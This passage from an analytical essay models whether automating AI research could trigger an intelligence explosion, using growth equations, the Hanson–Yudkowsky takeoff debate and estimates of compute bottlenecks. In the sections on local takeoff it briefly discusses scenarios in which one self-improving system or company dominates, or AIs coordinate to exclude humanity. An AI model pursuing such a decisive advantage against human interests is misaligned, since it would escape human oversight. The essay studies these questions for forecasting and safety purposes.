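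Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) point out in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* that Bloom and colleagues measured that research effort by spending, which covers equipment as well as people. The ratio for labour alone would be lower.

Even so, the figures change Yudkowsky's example of engineers who run on their own chips surprisingly little. He assumed that engineers working at a constant speed would double the speed of chips every 18 months, but in reality their number had to keep growing. If λ is 1 and β is 0.2, a ratio of 5, the second doubling takes 10.3 months instead of 9, and the third takes 5.9 instead of 4.5. All the doublings together take about 42 months instead of 36, so the singularity arrives only about six months later, even though progress in chips became 18 times as labour-intensive.

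Not all economists accept that ideas are getting harder to find. In *Growth is Getting Harder to Find, Not Ideas*, Fort, Goldschlag and colleagues (2026) found that American firms' patents per unit of research input have been rising. The average firm's growth has declined, after allowing for growth in its patents. *AI and the Real Bottlenecks to Growth*, from the Washington think tank Economic Innovation Group, explains why this matters for AI. If Bloom and colleagues are right that the constraint is lower gains per researcher, many AI researchers are exactly what the economy needs. If the problem lies elsewhere, more researchers might help much less.

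Patent counts are an awkward measure here because they don't show how much each invention improves anything. A firm could produce more patents per researcher while each patent improved its products less. Chip density measures improvement directly. A self-improving AI depends on the size of its improvements, so the evidence on chips is more relevant than the evidence on patents.

### When the researchers are software

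So far L has been a number of people, which better technology does not by itself increase. If AI does all the research, however, better algorithms supply more researchers. Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI alone might have enough computing power to run about 20 million of them. It can generate about 10 trillion tokens (short pieces of text) a day, and they treat 500,000 tokens as a researcher's working day because models produced about that many in runs of up to eight hours on one set of AI research tasks. The true figure could be ten times higher or lower, and the estimate assumes that an AI as good as a human expert would cost no more to run than today's systems.

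If a better algorithm halves the computing power that each AI researcher needs, the same chips can run 40 million of them. In general, the amount of AI research labour equals the computing power that it runs on, C, multiplied by algorithmic efficiency:

L = CA

Putting CA in place of L in Jones's equation gives:

dA/dt = δ(CA)^λ A^(1−β) = δC^λ A^(1+λ−β)

With computing power fixed, δC^λ is a constant. It takes the place of k in the growth equation, and the feedback exponent is:

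r = 1 + λ − β

Growth accelerates if λ is larger than β. Higher efficiency provides more researchers, which speeds up discovery by an amount that depends on λ, but it also uses up the easier ideas, which slows growth by an amount that depends on β.

The table works through two cases with the same number of chips throughout. In both, the first doubling of efficiency takes a year.

| | λ = 0.6, β = 0.4 | λ = 0.5, β = 0.8 |
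|---|---|---|
| r with a fixed number of human researchers | 0.6 | 0.2 |
| r when AI does all the research | 1.2 | 0.7 |
| Second doubling | 10.4 months | 14.8 months |
| Fifth doubling | 6.9 months | 28 months |
| Tenth doubling | 3.4 months | 78 months |
| First ten doublings | 5.8 years | 30 years |
| All doublings | 7.7 years | no limit |

In the first case, doubling efficiency doubles the number of AI researchers, which speeds up discovery by 52 per cent. New ideas also become harder to find, which cuts the resulting pace by 24 per cent and leaves the growth rate 15 per cent higher than before. In the second case, doubling the number of researchers speeds up discovery by 41 per cent, but the growing difficulty of finding ideas reduces that pace by 43 per cent, so the growth rate falls by 19 per cent. In both cases AI has fully automated research and keeps making itself more efficient,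 but progress accelerates only in the first.

The first two rows of the table show how the loop changes r. With a fixed number of people, r is 1 − β, which cannot be above 1 if ideas get harder to find. If the researchers run on their own improvements, r increases by λ. The loop, which Yudkowsky thought put a seed AI outside economics, appears here as one extra term in an exponent, in a model that Jones published thirteen years before the debate with Hanson.

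Others had taken the same step earlier. Ord found it in 1985 work by the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff, who modelled AI researchers taking over the work behind Moore's law and speeding up with each generation of chips. Economists had also applied a similar loop to people. In 1993, Michael Kremer studied population and technology over the past million years and found that growth rates had risen roughly in proportion to the number of people alive. His equations implied a finite-time singularity, because better technology supported more people, who then had more ideas. However, a human researcher takes about twenty years to raise, whereas an AI researcher can be added with a spare chip.

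### Growth that buys its own researchers

The equation for AI research holds the number of chips constant. In 2017, Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones considered a different loop, asking what would happen to economic growth if AI automated the production of ideas. Their paper derived conditions under which automation could make growth accelerate or even explode. Cunningham and colleagues describe it as the foundation of the economics of recursive self-improvement.

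New ideas raise output, people reinvest part of the output in more machines, and those machines produce more ideas. This mechanism works even if no machine becomes a better researcher. Solow's model shows how strong it can be. Suppose output equals A, the level of technology in the whole economy, multiplied by the cube root of capital. For any fixed A, capital eventually stops growing at a level proportional to A^1.5, so doubling A lets the economy maintain about 2.8 times as many machines.

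If those machines do all the research and their number keeps up with technology, r becomes 1 + 1.5λ − β. With λ = 0.6 and β = 0.4, r is 1.5. With λ = 0.5 and β = 0.8, r is 0.95, so growth still slows, but barely. Automating research changes Solow's conclusion about reinvestment because capital produces the better methods that his model took as given.

Growth can accelerate even when AI does only part of the research. Suppose AI does a share a of the research, people do the rest, and more of one can partly make up for less of the other. If the number of people and chips is fixed, one common way of combining AI and human work gives r = 1 + aλ − β. In the example with λ = 0.6 and β = 0.4, growth accelerates once AI does more than two thirds of the work. If AI cannot make up for missing human work at all, the number of people limits progress however much AI labour there is.

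Chan and colleagues note that the software loop is faster than the hardware loop because a company can use a better AI system for research almost immediately, while better hardware usually takes years of manufacturing and construction. They therefore focus on whether software alone could cause an explosion.

### More copies, faster copies and better minds

The equation L = CA describes a growing number of identical workers. Higher efficiency reduces the computation each one needs but doesn't make any of them smarter. The equation therefore covers only an explosion of AI labour, and Ord thinks the lack of a model of an actual intelligence explosion remains an important gap. This is a serious limitation, because Good and Yudkowsky were both writing about machines with better minds.

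Lower running costs can also be used for speed. If every researcher thinks twice as fast and every experiment takes half as long, the researchers complete a year's work in six months. Their number has not changed, so there is no extra duplication, and the pace of discovery doubles whatever λ is. If all the efficiency gains went into speed, r would be 2 − β.

With β = 0.8, that is 1.2. AI research in this field, which slowed down when efficiency gains were used to run more copies, would accelerate if they were used to run faster ones. Developers cannot choose freely between the two, because the steps of a computation often have to run in sequence and many experiments would not speed up. But the example supports Yudkowsky's complaint that treating labour as a single quantity hides important differences. Headcount and speed have different exponents, so a model that counts both as L will underestimate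 the effect of speed whenever λ is below 1.

Greater intelligence could enter the equation through δ, the productivity of research labour, which Jones's equation holds constant. Suppose instead that δ rises as A to the power μ. The exponent then becomes:

r = 1 + λ − β + μ

In the slower of the two cases, where r was 0.7, growth would accelerate if μ were above 0.3. That means each doubling of efficiency would have to double the number of researchers and also make each one at least 23 per cent more productive. In the economists' terms, Yudkowsky's claim about better minds is that μ will be large, whereas the model of identical copies sets it to zero.

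Ord treats the model of copies as something like a lower bound, but this holds only if the values used for λ and β are correct. If those values are too optimistic for AI researchers, the actual result could fall below that bound.

### Efficiency and capability in the 2026 trajectory

Chan and colleagues, who include the AI researchers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio as well as staff of OpenAI and Anthropic, try to cover both cheaper and more capable AI. They define an intelligence explosion as an acceleration that compresses years of progress into months or less, so nothing has to become infinite. They use Jones's equation but replace the number of researchers with "effective research labour", and they consider two extreme cases.

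In the first case, every improvement reduces the compute needed to run an AI system of a given ability. Doubling efficiency doubles the number of researchers that the same chips can run, as in L = CA. In the second case, every improvement reduces the compute needed for training. Developers use the same chips to train a more capable system, so they get better researchers instead of more of them. Chan and colleagues then assume that the effective number of researchers rises in proportion to these gains in capability, an assumption they call potentially questionable. Under this assumption, both cases lead to the same equation.

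Whether growth accelerates or slows can depend on that assumption. If doubling training efficiency makes the more capable system worth four of the old ones instead of two, the exponent r becomes 1 + 2λ − β, and the slowing case with λ = 0.5 and β = 0.8 accelerates, with r = 1.2. If the system is worth only 1.4 old ones, the exponent becomes 1 + λ/2 − β, and the accelerating case with λ = 0.6 and β = 0.4 slows down, with r = 0.9.

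The gain may be more than proportional because, as Chan and colleagues mention, even a huge number of mediocre researchers may be unable to replace one genius. This could be a deeper problem than a wrong exponent. If no number of mediocre researchers could make a certain discovery, the genius isn't equivalent to any number of them, and "effective research labour" has no definite value for that discovery. Economists could treat the two as separate inputs, as they already do with skilled and unskilled workers. They would then need to know how far each can replace the other, which Jones's equation does not require.

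Chan and colleagues also calculate how quickly progress might accelerate after full automation. They take λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01, which are averages of estimates for three areas of AI research, and assume that the first doubling of efficiency takes 4.5 months. They ignore possible shortages of computing power or data. Each doubling then takes about 76 per cent as long as the one before.

| Doublings completed | Months since full automation | Efficiency | Pace of progress |
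|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 4.5 | 2 | 1.3 |
| 3 | 10.6 | 8 | 2.3 |
| 5 | 14 | 32 | 3.9 |
| 9 | 17 | 512 | 11 |
| All | 19 | infinite | infinite |

After about 17 months, progress is more than ten times as fast as at the start. Only two months later, the equation makes it infinitely fast. Chan and colleagues do not believe this would happen, since some problems have to be solved in sequence and hardware speed is limited. But the tenfold speed-up comes so soon before the singularity that whatever makes the equation fail could also disrupt the speed-up.

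The value of λ, 1.40, is also strange, since Jones's model normally assumes that λ is at most 1. At 1.40, doubling the number of researchers multiplies the pace of discovery by 2.6, as though they helped one another much more than they duplicated one another's work. If λ were 1 and β stayed at 1.01, r would be 0.99, and growth would slow very slightly instead of accelerating.

That correction may be too harsh, because we can estimate only the ratio λ/β from a period of steady growth. If we keep the ratio and lower λ to 1, β falls to about 0.72 and the tenfold speed-up takes 23 months. With λ = 0.5, it takes 44 months. The conclusion that progress accelerates therefore depends on the ratio, while the forecast of 17 months also depends on the individual values of λ and β, which are less certain.

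This also explains a difference in notation. Chan and colleagues use r for the ratio λ/β, while Ord uses it for the exponent 1 + λ − β. Both are above 1 exactly when λ is greater than β. With λ = 0.6 and β = 0.4, the ratio is 1.5 and the exponent is 1.2. Halving both λ and β leaves the ratio at 1.5 but lowers the exponent to 1.1, and the same acceleration takes about twice as long.

Another difficulty is that the estimates come from data on training efficiency, whereas the number of AI researchers depends directly on the cost of running them. Chan and colleagues say it is unknown whether research effort has similar returns in lowering that cost.

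### Whether human exponents fit other minds

Both λ and β are estimated from data on human research. Cunningham and colleagues state that applying them to AI requires combining human researchers, AI researchers and computing power for experiments into one quantity of research effort, and assuming that all of it interacts in the same way with existing algorithms. One can then use past data on people to estimate what the same amount of effort from AI would achieve.

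The best argument for this assumption is that β may depend more on the subject than on who studies it. If the large savings in training a network come first, only small ones remain for the next researcher, human or AI. The history of chips fits this view, because productivity per researcher fell even though engineers in recent decades had far better computers than those of the early 1970s. Today's AI systems also learned largely from what people wrote and test ideas much as people do, so values of β estimated from human research are a reasonable starting point for the first systems to take over research.

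The opposing argument is that how hard improvements are to find depends on who is looking. Researchers may find only small savings because they have exhausted the approaches that occur to people, and a different kind of mind might notice others. β would then fall when the mind changed, and its value for human researchers, like the slope of the Phillips curve, would hold only while background conditions stayed the same. Cunningham and colleagues accept part of this argument. They doubt that anyone knows the right function for combining people, AI and experiments, because it depends on the returns to intelligence and on how people and AI differ, both of which researchers understand poorly.

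λ could be higher or lower for AIs doing research than for human researchers. A million copies of one model have the same training and may tend to try the same ideas, duplicating more work than a million people with different educations would. But the copies could also exchange results immediately and divide up the work more carefully than people do. The human λ reflects habits of competition, secrecy and publication that AIs need not share.

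Even if AI thinks exactly as people do, these models may not apply to an intelligence explosion. Chan and colleagues note that economists have checked them against growth of a few per cent a year, while an explosion would be much faster. They also calculate that the current pace of efficiency gains could increase an automated research workforce a hundredfold within months or years. The number of US researchers took seven decades to grow that much. An exponent that held over those decades, when people had time to open new fields and train for them, might not hold if the same increase takes a year.

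Cunningham and colleagues suggest a test for acceleration that doesn't require settling what intelligence is. It needs only the elasticity of research progress with respect to AI capability, which may be measurable while AI is doing part of the research. The measurement would include the effects of an unfamiliar way of thinking, even if no one could explain them. But it would apply only to the systems measured, and researchers would have to repeat it as AI became more capable and took over more of the work.

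## Whether improvements stay inside one system or are traded

The growth equation has a single quantity, A, with no indication of who holds it. If an AI keeps its improvements to itself, the equation describes that AI, and everyone else falls behind. If the improvements spread, the equation describes the whole economy. Either could happen with an algorithm, because any number of people can use it at once, but its owner can also keep it secret.

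Hanson's main disagreement with Yudkowsky's scenario was over whether improvements would stay inside one system. In *Recursive Self-Improvement*, Yudkowsky wrote that most critics disputed that a takeoff would be fast, whereas Hanson disputed that it would be local. Hanson gave less than a 1 per cent chance that a single hand-coded AI would suddenly go from nearly powerless to overwhelmingly powerful, and guessed that Yudkowsky would give more than 10 per cent.

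### UberTool and Engelbart

Hanson's test case was UberTool, an imaginary company that secretly uses its tools to improve its tools until it can dominate most industries. *Fund UberTool?* asked readers to judge the company's business plan as venture capitalists. Success would be worth so much that even a tiny chance of it would justify investing, so Hanson asked what could convince them that UberTool had one. Yudkowsky replied that the company would need an innovation clearly bigger than farming. He said he would also distrust an UberTool that talked about return on investment, because people who really believed in such a plan would not talk that way.

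The closest real example Hanson knew was Douglas Engelbart, the pioneer of the mouse and hypertext. Engelbart designed his tools to help people build better ones, but they did not make his team radically more productive, even at building tools. Hanson doubted that seeing modern software would have helped Engelbart much, because his team would still have lacked the thousands of small insights behind it.

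Yudkowsky agreed that Engelbart could not have outpaced the rest of the world, but *Engelbart: Insufficiently Recursive* gives a different reason. A word processor makes it easier to move text around, but the hard part of writing is finding good arguments, which happens in the brain. If Engelbart overestimated tenfold how much of a writer's effort went into struggling with the typewriter, an expected gain of 20 per cent would be only 2 per cent, and very little of that would go into designing the next tool.

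He also pointed out that a small company gets most of its technology from outside. If it creates 1 per cent of the progress it uses, making its own staff 50 per cent more productive speeds up its overall progress by 0.5 per cent. The table extends his example to larger shares and larger gains, assuming that outside progress continues at the same pace.

| Productivity of the company's own research | Overall pace if it makes 1% of the progress it uses | If it makes 10% | If it makes 50% |
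|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 times | 1.005 | 1.05 | 1.25 |
| 10 times | 1.09 | 1.9 | 5.5 |
| 100 times | 2 | 11 | 51 |
| 1,000 times | 11 | 101 | 501 |

Engelbart was near the top left of the table. Yudkowsky thought it would be "a different story" if UberTool were itself a mind and could automate more and more of the intellectual work that outsiders do. UberTool would then move down the table as it became more productive, and to the right as it relied less on other people. A company that cut itself off completely would do worse than the figures in the table. If it had been making 1 per cent of the progress it used, it would have to become 100 times as productive to keep its old pace.

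### Why Hanson expected the closed system to lose

Hanson's argument begins with the view that most progress consists of many small pieces, and that few insights improve everything at once. Yudkowsky expected the largest gains to come from improving a mind's architecture (its overall design, including how it learns and stores memories) rather than its content (such as facts, skills and tricks for particular problems).

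In a 2010 post, *Is the City-ularity Near?*, Hanson compared minds to cities. By one estimate, the land around New York was worth $28 trillion in 2006, mainly because of how people had organised the city. Anyone who discovered a deep theory of cities could in principle build a better city, collect trillions and use the money to develop a still better theory. Nobody worries about this, he wrote, because cities work well by getting lots of details right. He expected minds to improve gradually for the same reason, since their parts depend on one another in ways that nobody understands well enough to redesign a mind from scratch.

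Small improvements are usually useful to more than one project. If a hundred projects each find one useful trick a month and share them, each gains a hundred tricks a month, while a project that neither shares nor receives gains only its own. The closed project can still win if its one trick is worth more than all the others together, but that is unlikely if progress consists of small improvements. The projects that trade therefore grow together, and faster than the closed one.

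Hanson had made a more general version of this argument in a 1999 essay, which he excerpted in *Dreams of Autarky*. He thought futurists picture self-sufficient units, such as space colonies or factories that build everything they need, because humans evolved in small tribes that were largely self-sufficient. A local takeoff requires one area of technology where progress depends only on advances in that area, where a small group can keep making those advances at will, and where progress is enough to take over the world. Hanson accepted that isolated groups were becoming more capable, but said they were still far behind groups connected to everyone else.

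This argument is strongest against a project that cuts itself off from others. A project that keeps its own work secret can still read what others publish and buy what they sell, as assumed in the table. So Hanson also needed to explain why the owner of a great improvement would sell it.

Carl Shulman and Robin Hanson debated this question for emulations, which are software copies of human brains. Shulman argued that the first company to run emulations more cheaply than it could hire people would get far more research for its money than its rivals. It would have good reason to keep the design secret, because competition would drive down its profits once others had it. Hanson answered that using an emulation in-house costs the company whatever it could have earned by renting it out. Suppose an emulation costs $10 a day to run and would rent for $200 a day. A company that uses it for its own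 research spends the $10 and gives up $190 of profit, so it effectively pays the same $200 as an outside customer.

Hanson is right that a company that keeps its improvements secret gives up the income it could earn by selling them, but it might do so willingly if it expected a long lead to be worth more. Yudkowsky also noted that a company can sell some of what it has and keep the rest, as many software firms do when they sell a service and keep the source code secret.

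### An economy that doubles in weeks

Hanson objected to a local takeoff, but he forecast that the whole world economy would grow faster than almost any economist would consider possible. His colleague Bryan Caplan, writing for Econlib (2013), agreed that superintelligence would arrive gradually and in many places if it arrived at all, but was surprised that Hanson found it plausible.

The forecast comes from *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (Hanson 1998), which fits curves to estimates of world output over the past two million years. Hanson treated history as a series of growth modes. Each mode begins as a small part of the old economy, grows at its own faster rate, and eventually becomes most of the economy. The table gives the doubling times from his preferred fit, followed by the rounded ones he later used in *The Great Cycle Rule*.

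| Growth mode | When it began to dominate | Doubling time, preferred fit | Doubling time, rounded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Foraging | 2 million BC | 224,000 years | 250,000 years |
| Farming | 4856 BC | 909 years | 1,000 years |
| Industry | 2020 | 6.3 years | 15 years |

Hanson used the largest animal brains, which had doubled in size about every 34 million years, as an earlier comparison. With brain growth included, each growth mode was roughly 140 to 250 times as fast as the one before. A similar jump from the current doubling time of 6.3 years would bring it down to 1.3 to 2.3 weeks. Hanson thought this might well happen within a century. In his illustration, a new mode that became noticeable in 2041 would by 2047 have multiplied the economy by more than all growth since two million BC.

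His other fit, which added a fourth mode between farming and industry, gave a range from under three weeks to four years. The range is wide because the fourth mode makes some past jumps much smaller. In the December 2000 version, Hanson (2000) claimed only that the pattern "weakly suggests" a new mode with a doubling time measured in days.

The preferred fit overestimated growth. It predicted that industry would become the larger part of the economy in 2020. At that point it averages the growth rates of farming and industry, which implies that world output should have been doubling every 12 or 13 years, but doubling actually takes about 25. With the rounded figures, which assume slower industrial growth, the same calculation gives a next doubling time of between three weeks and three months.

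The same history can also look like one continuous acceleration that later faded. In *Hyperbolic growth*, a blog post based on economic historian Brad DeLong's estimates, the doubling time of world output falls from 1,000 years for the doubling that ended in the year 1000 to 15 years for the one that ended in 1975, then rises to 20 years for the next. A growth modeller commenting on *Does economic history point toward a singularity* thought the data were so bad that sophisticated mathematics might add little to a verbal argument. Another commenter, in a discussion of *Phase transitions and AGI*, noted that we can learn little about the timing of the next jump from so few earlier ones.

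These curves don't show who gained from the growth, so Hanson relied on a separate pattern. Humans displaced their closest relatives, but farming spread partly by imitation, and industry spread even more easily. In his 2013 summary of the debate, he argued that the gains from the last three jumps were shared more and more equally, and that the jumps seemed mainly due to better ways of sharing innovations.

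Three cases are weak evidence of a trend, and Hanson's own growth forecast gives a reason to doubt that it will continue. When output doubles every 25 years, a country eight weeks behind the leader has output within 0.5 per cent of the leader's. If output doubled every two weeks, the same delay would leave that country with a sixteenth of the leader's output. Growth that fast would stay widely shared only if innovations also spread much faster than they do now.

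### Why the chimpanzees got nothing

Yudkowsky's favourite counterexample was the human brain. In *Surprised by Brains*, he imagined two observers arguing about what early humans would become. The sceptic expects chimpanzees to share in the coming growth because of Ricardo's law of comparative advantage, the principle that two parties can both gain from trade even if one is worse at everything. A surgeon who types quickly, for example, still gains by hiring a slower typist. The other observer replies that nothing a chimpanzee could offer in return would be worth the effort of explaining an idea to it.

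Hanson answered that chimpanzees did not share in humans' gains because useful genes rarely cross from one species to another. The changes that improved human brains could spread only as humans spread. Among people, innovations also spread by imitation and conversation, which has limited the lead of the first group to have them. He asked Yudkowsky what barrier would keep one AI's innovations from reaching the others.

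Yudkowsky listed several barriers to trading improvements in a comment on *Total Nano Domination*. AI projects had little design in common, so a part that worked in one mind might not work in another, and he saw very little sharing of learned content even among the AI programs of 2008. He expected large insights to create large gaps between projects. Even if AIs traded improvements, people could not install a better memory algorithm in their own brains.

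If many AIs trade improvements and advance together, Hanson is right that growth is not local, but people could still be left behind, as chimpanzees were. Yudkowsky imagined such AIs reaching a compromise that excluded humanity. Hanson replied that even an unfriendly AI might prefer trade to war. This disagreement is about whether people would have anything left to sell or could keep what they own, and it doesn't depend on how improvements spread among machines.

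In the post itself, Yudkowsky argued that short leads matter more as researchers get faster. If emulations think 10,000 times as fast as people, a lead of 50 minutes gives them almost a year of extra work. If they use that year to find another improvement of 50 per cent, and then another, rivals who would have caught up easily at human speed might never do so. He claimed only that races become less stable when a group can apply its improvements to its own research immediately, not that this outcome was certain.

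### Leads since 2024

By Epoch AI's count, the lead in AI changed hands 17 times between February 2024 and June 2026, or about once every seven weeks. This is consistent with improvements spreading quickly or several companies finding them at the same time. A company compounding a private advantage should have held the lead for longer and longer.

The public lead can change hands often even if one company is always ahead. Suppose a company is always two months ahead of its rival internally, and each releases a model every six months, in alternation. The rival's model comes out three months after the leader's. By then the rival is a month's progress beyond the leader's last release, so it takes first place. The public lead therefore changes four times a year. This makes Epoch's count good evidence against a lead of a year or more, but poor evidence against a lead of a few months.

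Open models, whose weights anyone can download, were about four months behind the best closed ones in 2026. They have caught up so quickly partly because AI developers share more than Yudkowsky expected in 2008. Nearly all leading language models use some form of the transformer, a network design that researchers at Google published in 2017, so a training method that works for one company has a good chance of working for another. Yudkowsky was closer to the truth about sharing finished parts of a model, because developers generally can't cut a skill out of one network's weights and paste it into a differently built one. But they can train a new network on an old one's answers.

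The success of the transformer also gives some support to each side of the argument about content and architecture. One fairly simple design improved performance on a wide range of tasks, as Yudkowsky would have predicted, and it did far more than the hand-entered knowledge that Lenat spent his career on. But most of the knowledge in a language model comes from text that millions of people wrote, which fits Hanson's view that a capable mind needs a vast amount of content from outside.

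Secrecy has increased as AI has become more valuable. OpenAI withheld GPT-4's size and training method from its 2023 technical report, citing competition and safety. In September 2024, it previewed o1, a model that reasons at length before answering, without publishing its training method in detail. In January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, which performed close to o1 on several mathematics and programming tests, and published its weights and a description of its method. Keeping the method private had protected OpenAI's lead for about four months. This is only one case, however, and it is well known because a rival succeeded. Outsiders don't know how many other private methods no rival has found.

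AI companies have mostly chosen the middle course Yudkowsky described, selling the use of their models while keeping the weights and training methods to themselves. Hanson can point out that they do sell, because they need the money. But customers who rent a model don't learn how to build a better one, and its developer can use a stronger system for its own research before releasing it. From outside, UberTool would look much like these companies until its developers revealed what they had.

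The data so far come from a period when people directed the research and each company took many of its methods from others. Yudkowsky also expected no runaway leader under those conditions. His view would gain support if the gap between companies widened as AI took over more of the research, especially if rivals could not reproduce the leader's methods even after seeing its products. Hanson's view would gain support if followers also used AI to catch up faster, so the gap stayed small while everyone sped up.

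Measuring the gap between leading AI models and their followers in months could hide how far behind the followers are in capability. The length of task that AI can complete has recently doubled about every four months, so a model four months behind is about one doubling behind. If progress became ten times as fast and the lag stayed at four months, followers would be ten doublings behind, and the leading models could complete tasks about a thousand times as long. To keep the gap at one doubling, the lag would have to shrink to about 12 days.

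## What a self-improving AI still needs: chips, experiments and people

A company that keeps its best algorithms secret still has to buy chips, and so do its rivals. Hanson complained in 2008 that Yudkowsky's scenario of engineers who run on their own chips left out inputs that do not speed up. In AI research, the most obvious such input is experiments, in which researchers train networks with and without a change and compare the results. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that in 2024 OpenAI used 90 per cent of its research and development computing power for experiments and 10 per cent for final training runs. Rewriting its own code may help an AI think of more changes to try, but does not give it more chips to test them on.

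The exponent r = 1 + λ − β treats thinking as the only input to research. If research also needs experiments, and ideas get harder to find, each further gain may take more experiments than the last. Progress could then slow down no matter how many AI researchers there were, because they would have to wait for results.

### Complements and substitutes

The better extra thinking can make up for a shortage of experiments, the less that shortage holds research back. Two inputs are complements if more of one helps little without more of the other, like lorries and drivers. They are substitutes if one can replace much of the other, like lorries and goods trains.

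Economists measure this with the *elasticity of substitution*, σ. It is the percentage by which a company that minimises its costs changes the ratio between two inputs when their relative price changes by 1 per cent. Suppose researchers become twice as expensive relative to chips. If σ is 2, the company will use four times as many chips per researcher. If σ is 0.5, it will use only 41 per cent more, because it cannot do without the researchers. Inputs are complements when σ is below 1 and substitutes when it is above 1.

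Let L be the amount of thinking and E the computing power for experiments, with equal weights. When σ is 0.5, a standard production function gives research output as:

R = 2/(1/L + 1/E)

When σ is 2, the same function becomes R = (½√L + ½√E)². The table keeps E at 1 and increases only the thinking.

| Thinking | Output if σ = 0.5 | Output if σ = 1 | Output if σ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
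| 10 | 1.8 | 3.2 | 4.3 |
| 100 | 1.98 | 10 | 30 |
| Unlimited | 2 | no limit | no limit |

With σ at 0.5, ten times as much thinking gives 1.8 times the output from the same experiments, and even unlimited thinking only doubles it. With σ at 2, a hundred times as much thinking gives about 30 times the output.

This difference can decide whether a loop accelerates. In the earlier case with λ = 0.6 and β = 0.4, r was 1.2 when thinking was the only input. If experiments matter as much as thinking at the start, r begins at 0.9 whatever σ is. If σ is 0.5, r then falls towards 0.6, its value for a fixed number of human researchers, because extra thinking adds almost nothing. If σ is 2, r rises as thinking replaces experiments, and it passes 1 once thinking has quadrupled.

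### What company data show

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, made a first attempt to estimate σ for leading AI companies. Their data start in 2014 for DeepMind, 2016 for OpenAI, 2022 for Anthropic and 2023 for DeepSeek, and run to 2024. They have fewer than 30 observations, each covering one company in one year.

They compared each company's computing power per employee with the price of an employee relative to computing power. Computing power became much cheaper relative to staff over these years. If companies responded by raising computing power per employee by a larger percentage than the relative price changed, the two inputs are substitutes.

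Whitfill and Wu did this in two ways, which give opposite answers. One treats the input as raw computing power for research. The other treats it as the number of experiments close in size to the company's biggest training runs. These experiments become more expensive as models grow, and their price has risen faster than wages.

| Data | σ, raw computing power | σ, frontier experiments |
|---|---|---|
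| All companies and years | 2.58 | −0.10 |
| From 2020 onwards | 1.49 | −0.77 |
| DeepMind only | 2.30 | −0.01 |
| Chip prices calculated differently | 0.89 | −0.13 |

A negative σ is impossible in Whitfill and Wu's model, but the estimate of −0.10 is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If σ is zero, extra thinking achieves nothing without more frontier experiments. An intelligence explosion with a fixed stock of chips would then require a negative β, which means that ideas get easier to find. In that case, a fixed number of human researchers would also produce an explosion, which Whitfill and Wu find fairly implausible. If σ is 2.58, an explosion requires the usual condition that λ is larger than β.

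They describe the results as uncertain and do not claim to know which version is right. The raw version uses better data, but if it were correct, adding the size of training runs to the analysis should not have changed the estimate, which fell from 2.58 to −0.10. They describe all their checks as qualitatively similar, although 0.89 is below 1, the line between substitutes and complements. It is only just below, since with equal weights a σ of 0.89 would still let unlimited thinking raise output about 325-fold. The estimate from 2020 onwards is also too imprecise to rule out a value below 1.

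The data have other weaknesses. The headcounts include staff who do no research, and many of the wages come from job advertisements and salary websites. Most seriously, Whitfill and Wu had no record of how much computing power went to research, so they assumed it was always a third of the amount used for training, based on a news report about OpenAI's spending in 2024. The estimate that Cunningham and colleagues cite for the same company and year implies that research used nine times as much as training, though it may count different things.

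The method uses only changes, so the results would be biased if the ratio moved over time, but not if it was wrong by the same factor every year. The assumption also means that the number of frontier experiments never changes in the data, as Whitfill and Wu acknowledge. The estimate near zero therefore reflects how companies' headcounts moved, and it is weak evidence about what would happen if researchers had more or fewer experiments.

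Ho and Whitfill (2025) conclude in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* that the debate rests on shakier data than most people realise. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that companies give research teams randomly chosen amounts of staff and computing power, or use AI in place of the extra staff to save money. A cheaper option is to ask managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the computing power, or both.

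But doubling the thinking is probably too small a change to settle the matter. In the example above, it raises output by 33 per cent if σ is 0.5 and by 46 per cent if σ is 2, and few managers could guess precisely enough to tell these apart. With ten times the thinking, the gains are 82 per cent and 333 per cent, so a test at that scale with AI researchers would be much more informative.

### Whether better researchers need fewer experiments

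Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI, replied to the sceptics in detail in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). Economists' estimates of σ for labour and capital elsewhere in the economy run from about 0.45 to 0.87. If they are applied to AI research with equal weights, they would limit software progress to between 2 and 100 times its present pace. An estimate of 0.7 for American manufacturing gives a limit of about six times.

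Forethought considers any limit below ten times implausible. With unlimited skilled thinking, a company could design better experiments, run smaller ones and stop failures early. A washing-machine factory has no close equivalent of these savings. The estimates also come from settings where the ratio of labour to capital varied only about twofold, and they measure the effect of more workers rather than smarter ones. Forethought's best guess for σ is between 0.83 and 1, which would allow a long acceleration before chips became the main constraint. It gives a 10 to 40 per cent chance that software alone could raise effective training compute 100,000-fold within a year.

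These are judgements, based partly on conversations with AI researchers. Forethought also thinks the exact value within this range would matter little early on, but its formula gives noticeably different results quite soon. A thousandfold increase in thinking multiplies output by about 32 if σ is 1 and by about 10 if it is 0.83.

Forethought has another argument that does not depend on σ. If an algorithm becomes twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers and twice as many experiments on models of a given ability. Both inputs double, so research output doubles, and r returns to 1 + λ − β. Forethought's *Will AI R&D automation cause a software intelligence explosion?* points out that better algorithms have made experiments and training runs more efficient.

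This does not work for frontier experiments. The company will use the better algorithm in its largest training run too, so an experiment one hundredth the size of that run still takes one hundredth of the run's computing power. Much of the disagreement is therefore about whether researchers can learn what they need from small experiments.

Some evidence suggests they often can't. Josephson (2025), in *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?*, reports that the algorithmic improvements that help most at large scale take the most computing power to find and validate. Cunningham and colleagues cite a similar finding for the early stage of training, in which a network learns to predict text. Algorithms for that stage became about 2.5 times as efficient each year at the frontier but only 1.5 times at small scale.

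History provides some evidence on the other side. Over the past decade, the largest training runs grew much faster than the world's supply of AI chips, so the number of frontier experiments anyone could run fell considerably. Forethought argues that algorithmic progress should have slowed if those experiments were the bottleneck, but it did not. Companies hired many more researchers during that time, but extra researchers could not have compensated if σ were near zero. Progress likely continued because researchers became better at learning from small runs. Scaling laws, for instance, let them use results from much smaller models to estimate how well a large one will predict text.

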